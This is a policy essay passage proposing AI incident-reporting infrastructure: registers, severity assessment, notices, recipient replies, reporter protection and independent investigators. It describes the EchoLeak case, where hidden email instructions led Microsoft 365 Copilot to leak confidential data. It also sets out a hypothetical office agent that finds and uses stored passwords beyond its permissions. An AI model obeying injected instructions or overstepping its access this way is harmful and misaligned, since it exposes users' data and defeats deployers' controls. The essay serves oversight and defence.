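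A new register could also add to the paperwork it was meant to reduce. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), a study of nine safety-critical industries, reports that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. An AI register would add another requirement unless agencies agreed to accept a single report for several purposes. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a federated framework and cites healthcare, where the lack of one has left reporting fragmented and inconsistent. Under such a framework, bank and hospital regulators could keep their own incident records but use common fields and case numbers.

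The register would then have to get each case to the right people. Bommasani and colleagues told California that infrastructure was badly needed to notify everyone affected by a vulnerability, including suppliers of training data and companies whose products use the model. Deployers would also need help choosing what to read. *RiskLens* (2026) presents an experimental tool that ranks past incidents by their relevance to a particular product, using technical, operational and user-facing attributes. A hospital could use a similar tool to find cases involving agents that read patients' records.

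### Who should judge how serious a fault is?

Aviation is more a cautionary example here than one to copy, because the FAA accepted Boeing's judgement that a broken bearing did not endanger the MD-11. Judging danger is even harder for AI developers, who often do not know what their models are used for. An agent that sometimes deletes old files is a nuisance in a photo collection but a danger in a hospital. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue that many risks of advanced models depend heavily on context and may become apparent only after deployment. A deployer knows that context but may not know how often the fault occurs or whether the next update will make it worse, so an outside assessor could question both the developer and the deployer.

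Leaving the judgement to companies also invites evasion. Wei and Heim describe how the US road safety regulator asked carmakers for documents about safety defects without clearly defining which ones it meant. Carmakers gave confusing answers and denied that the problems concerned safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified.

A numerical threshold can remove the need to judge whether an incident is significant. For their financial database, Gupta and colleagues would count an AI-driven trade as significant if it moved a price by more than 5% or produced a volume more than 20% above or below the 30-day average. Few other AI faults can be measured so easily, and companies can exploit gaps in any rule. Some US states used to exempt thefts of encrypted data from breach notification, and companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the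 encryption key. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

Where no measure exists, a small panel of assessors could give a provisional rating within days and revise it as evidence arrives. The panel should read the logs before the developer's conclusion, because in the experiments described earlier, groups whose members heard one another's preferences first were much less likely to find the right answer.

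A shortage of experts could easily make this practice ineffective. The FAA had only one recognised expert in its own risk method, and AI companies compete for the people a panel would need. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators with access to confidential incident data may lack the skill to analyse it. A panel that could only check the developer's arithmetic would be approving the analysis without independently judging it.

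### Stating the worst credible outcome

Boeing's letters about the MD-11 bearing gave UPS the impression that the problem was almost harmless. A rule that every notice must state the worst credible outcome might not have helped, because Boeing did not consider the loss of an engine credible. A second requirement, to state the worst damage already seen, would have made Boeing mention a bent lug and a cracked one, regardless of how severe it thought the problem was.

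The worst credible outcome of an agent's fault depends mainly on what the deployer lets the agent do, so a useful notice would describe the worst credible outcome under different permissions. For example, an agent that ignores access limits might reveal private files if it can only read them, but if it can also use email, it could send them to strangers. A developer that predicted disaster in every notice would protect itself legally, but its customers would soon stop reading the notices.

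The risk of helping attackers can justify leaving the method of an attack out of a public warning, but it rarely justifies leaving out the consequence. In 2025 researchers found a flaw they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. As Ezell and colleagues note, public advisories described what happened but not the sensitive details of how and why the assistant complied. A company's managers could learn from the advisories what was at stake, but outsiders could not judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

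Developers could write two versions of a serious notice: a public one that describes the consequences and protective steps, and a confidential one that contains the technical evidence. Bommasani and colleagues similarly suggest publishing general information about risks and giving details of a specific vulnerability first to the parties that can fix it.

### Making recipients answer

UPS read both of Boeing's letters and changed nothing, and Boeing received no reply that might have led it to ask why. Controllers near Washington proposed moving a dangerous helicopter route and never learned why their managers did not act. Requiring recipients to answer such warnings would create a record of who decided to do nothing and why, though recipients could still disagree. The NTSB and the FAA already work this way. When the NTSB rejected some of the FAA's replies after the Washington collision, the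 public could see where they disagreed.

A deployer could answer briefly, saying whether it uses the affected version, whether its system has the kind of access that makes the fault dangerous, and what it will do and by when. Even so, if 10,000 deployers each spent an hour answering a notice, the total would be more than five years of full-time work for one person, which only a serious notice would justify.

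Developers of hosted models have an advantage in getting customers to respond to warnings over aircraft manufacturers such as Boeing, which cannot stop an airline from flying. Developers can display a notice in each customer's account, see which customers still use an old version and, if their contracts permit, suspend a dangerous function until the customer replies.

The duty becomes much weaker further down the chain. Software companies would have to pass each notice on to their own customers and collect the answers, and users of downloaded models may never receive it. A deployer could also lie about which model it runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses this possibility and assesses 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use. Major providers already have the commercial technology behind 15 of them, but these are ready only if the deployer cooperates and users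 have limited skill and resources.

Some answers, such as a promise to take safety seriously, are worthless, so governments would need to check a sample. Governments would also have to answer promptly themselves, since an agency that checks its inbox once a day cannot reasonably demand replies within hours.

### Protecting those who report

Most people who see an AI system nearly cause harm have no legal duty to report it, yet these near misses contain much of the available evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If an AI fault caused harm once every two years and near misses were 300 times as common, there would be 150 near misses a year. Even if people reported only 2% of them, the first report would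 arrive after about four months on average.

Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI, and aviation's success with ASRS may be hard to repeat. The US railway regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to join. The developers compete fiercely, their models cause harm in many industries, and they have almost no trade unions to help run a scheme. A close partnership between developers and a regulator might also give the companies too much influence over the rules.

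People who report AI hazards would need different protection from pilots. A pilot who reports to NASA wants to keep a licence that the FAA could suspend. An AI engineer has no licence to lose but may fear dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so a regulator's promise not to penalise them would offer little comfort. Removing names would also conceal less, because the United States has many thousands of pilots but only a few companies train the most advanced models. A description of an unusual fault could reveal which company was involved.

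Companies may also worry about being punished for what they report. The European Commission includes both early warning and clear accountability among the aims of the EU's duty to report serious incidents. Wei and Heim found that systems with both aims are rare, because people hesitate to report to an agency that may fine them. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins. For the most advanced general-purpose models, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal explains. This is weaker protection than ASRS offers, because an authority that learns of a fault from a report could still investigate the company.

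But removing penalties altogether would go too far. In US states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. A better system would require companies to report serious harm to a regulator and let anyone report a near miss confidentially to a body that cannot impose penalties. The law could protect the confidential report without protecting the facts in it, as it does for pilots who report to NASA.

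Several American proposals contain similar ideas. Bommasani and colleagues favour mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They would begin with a narrow list of harms and revise it as reports came in. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto (2025) asks Congress for a voluntary national reporting hub.

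Other proposals would make reporting almost effortless. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* suggests a button in every AI product that sends a report to both the company and a joint safety body. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could file reports themselves, with filters to limit the number of useless ones. Reports from people would still matter. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors found the rest. But an analyst can learn little from a button click unless the report also includes the model's version and the user's request.

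### An investigator separate from the regulator

Nobody counted all ten MD-11 bearing failures until NTSB investigators compared the records of Boeing, the FAA and the airlines. A regulator could have done this, but it would have been investigating its own decisions as well as the manufacturer's. Wei and Heim attribute much of the NTSB's success to its lack of regulatory power and its insulation from politics. Companies also cooperate because taking part in an investigation gives them access to its information. CSET proposes an investigative safety board for significant AI incidents.

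Ezell and colleagues set out the evidence that an AI investigator would need:

- activity logs, including the instructions the agent received, the material it read, its written reasoning and its actions;
- the exact version of the model, its settings, and records of recent changes to the model and the software around it;
- details of the tools the agent used, such as a browser or a payment account, and what each tool allowed it to do.

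An investigator could use this evidence to tell whether the developer trained or configured the system badly, something in its surroundings misled it, or the agent failed at a particular step, such as noticing an instruction or choosing an action. An agent's written reasoning can help locate that step, but it does not always match the process that produced the action.

AI companies may delete the evidence before an investigation begins. In 2025 Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored except where the law required it. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare intrusion, so after a similar incident, logs kept for only 30 days might already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs longer where agents handle money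 or other sensitive matters. But logs may contain medical details or trade secrets, which is a strong reason not to store everything for years. Companies could routinely store less if an investigator had the power to order them to stop deleting relevant records, but only if somebody reported the incident before the records were deleted.

Company records could also have gaps, since some companies deliberately write down less when they fear a lawsuit. An NTSB investigation can last more than a year, and an AI developer may replace a model several times in that period. An investigator of AI incidents would therefore have to publish early safety notices, as the NTSB can, and treat the final report mainly as a guide to how the organisations failed.

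### The same fault, seen four times

In a hypothetical case, a developer updates a hosted office agent on 1 March. When the new version cannot open a file, it sometimes searches for a stored password and uses it. Four organisations notice this within a month. The table shows how their observations would move through today's channels, and then through a shared register whose operator can call on outside assessors.

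| Observer | Who learns and could act today | Who could act with a register | Where the register could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March: an insurer finds that the agent has opened a payroll file | Only the insurer, which moves the file | The operator opens a case and alerts the developer, which could search its logs | The insurer blames its own settings and reports nothing |
| 10 March: a law firm traces an administrator's login to the agent | The developer's customer support staff, if the firm complains | The operator adds the report to the case, and assessors could begin work | The firm describes a "suspicious login", and nobody makes the match |
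| 17 March: an outside tester sees the behaviour in 4 of 200 runs | The developer's security staff, who have 90 days before the tester publishes | Assessors have a measured rate and could press for a notice to all deployers | The developer has changed the version and cannot reproduce the fault |
| 24 March: a rival comparing the agent with its own sees both do it | The rival, and other members of the Frontier Model Forum if it tells them | Every developer in the scheme could test its own agents | The rival repairs its agent quietly to protect its reputation |

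Today, the developer may receive two reports in two departments and not connect them. Nobody has suffered serious harm, so the European and Californian reporting laws probably do not require a report. The developer might still repair the agent within days of the tester's message. But the insurer, the law firm and every other customer would also need to know that the agent may have used their passwords since 1 March, and the developer could repair the agent without telling them.

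With the register, a notice could go out on 18 March. It would describe the worst event so far, in which an agent used an administrator's login, and the worst credible outcome, which might be an unauthorised transfer by an agent with access to payments. It would tell deployers to move stored passwords out of the agent's reach and check their logs from 1 March. An attacker would learn little from this. Deployers would have to answer within, say, three days, and the developer could withdraw the update in the meantime.

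All of this depends on people reporting what they see. If each of the four observers has a 50% chance of reporting, the register has a 69% chance of receiving at least two reports. If each has only a 20% chance, the register's chance falls to 18%. For an operator willing to act on one well-documented report, the chance of receiving at least one is 94% in the first case and 59% in the second. So the number of reports required before acting, and whether people feel protected enough to report, could matter more than the quality of the database.

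The rival has seen its own agent behave in the same way, but the cause may be different, and the first developer's repair will not correct the rival's agent. If the operator closes the case as soon as that repair is made, the rival's customers will remain exposed while the case is marked as solved. The operator should keep the case open until every developer in the scheme has tested its own agents and replied.
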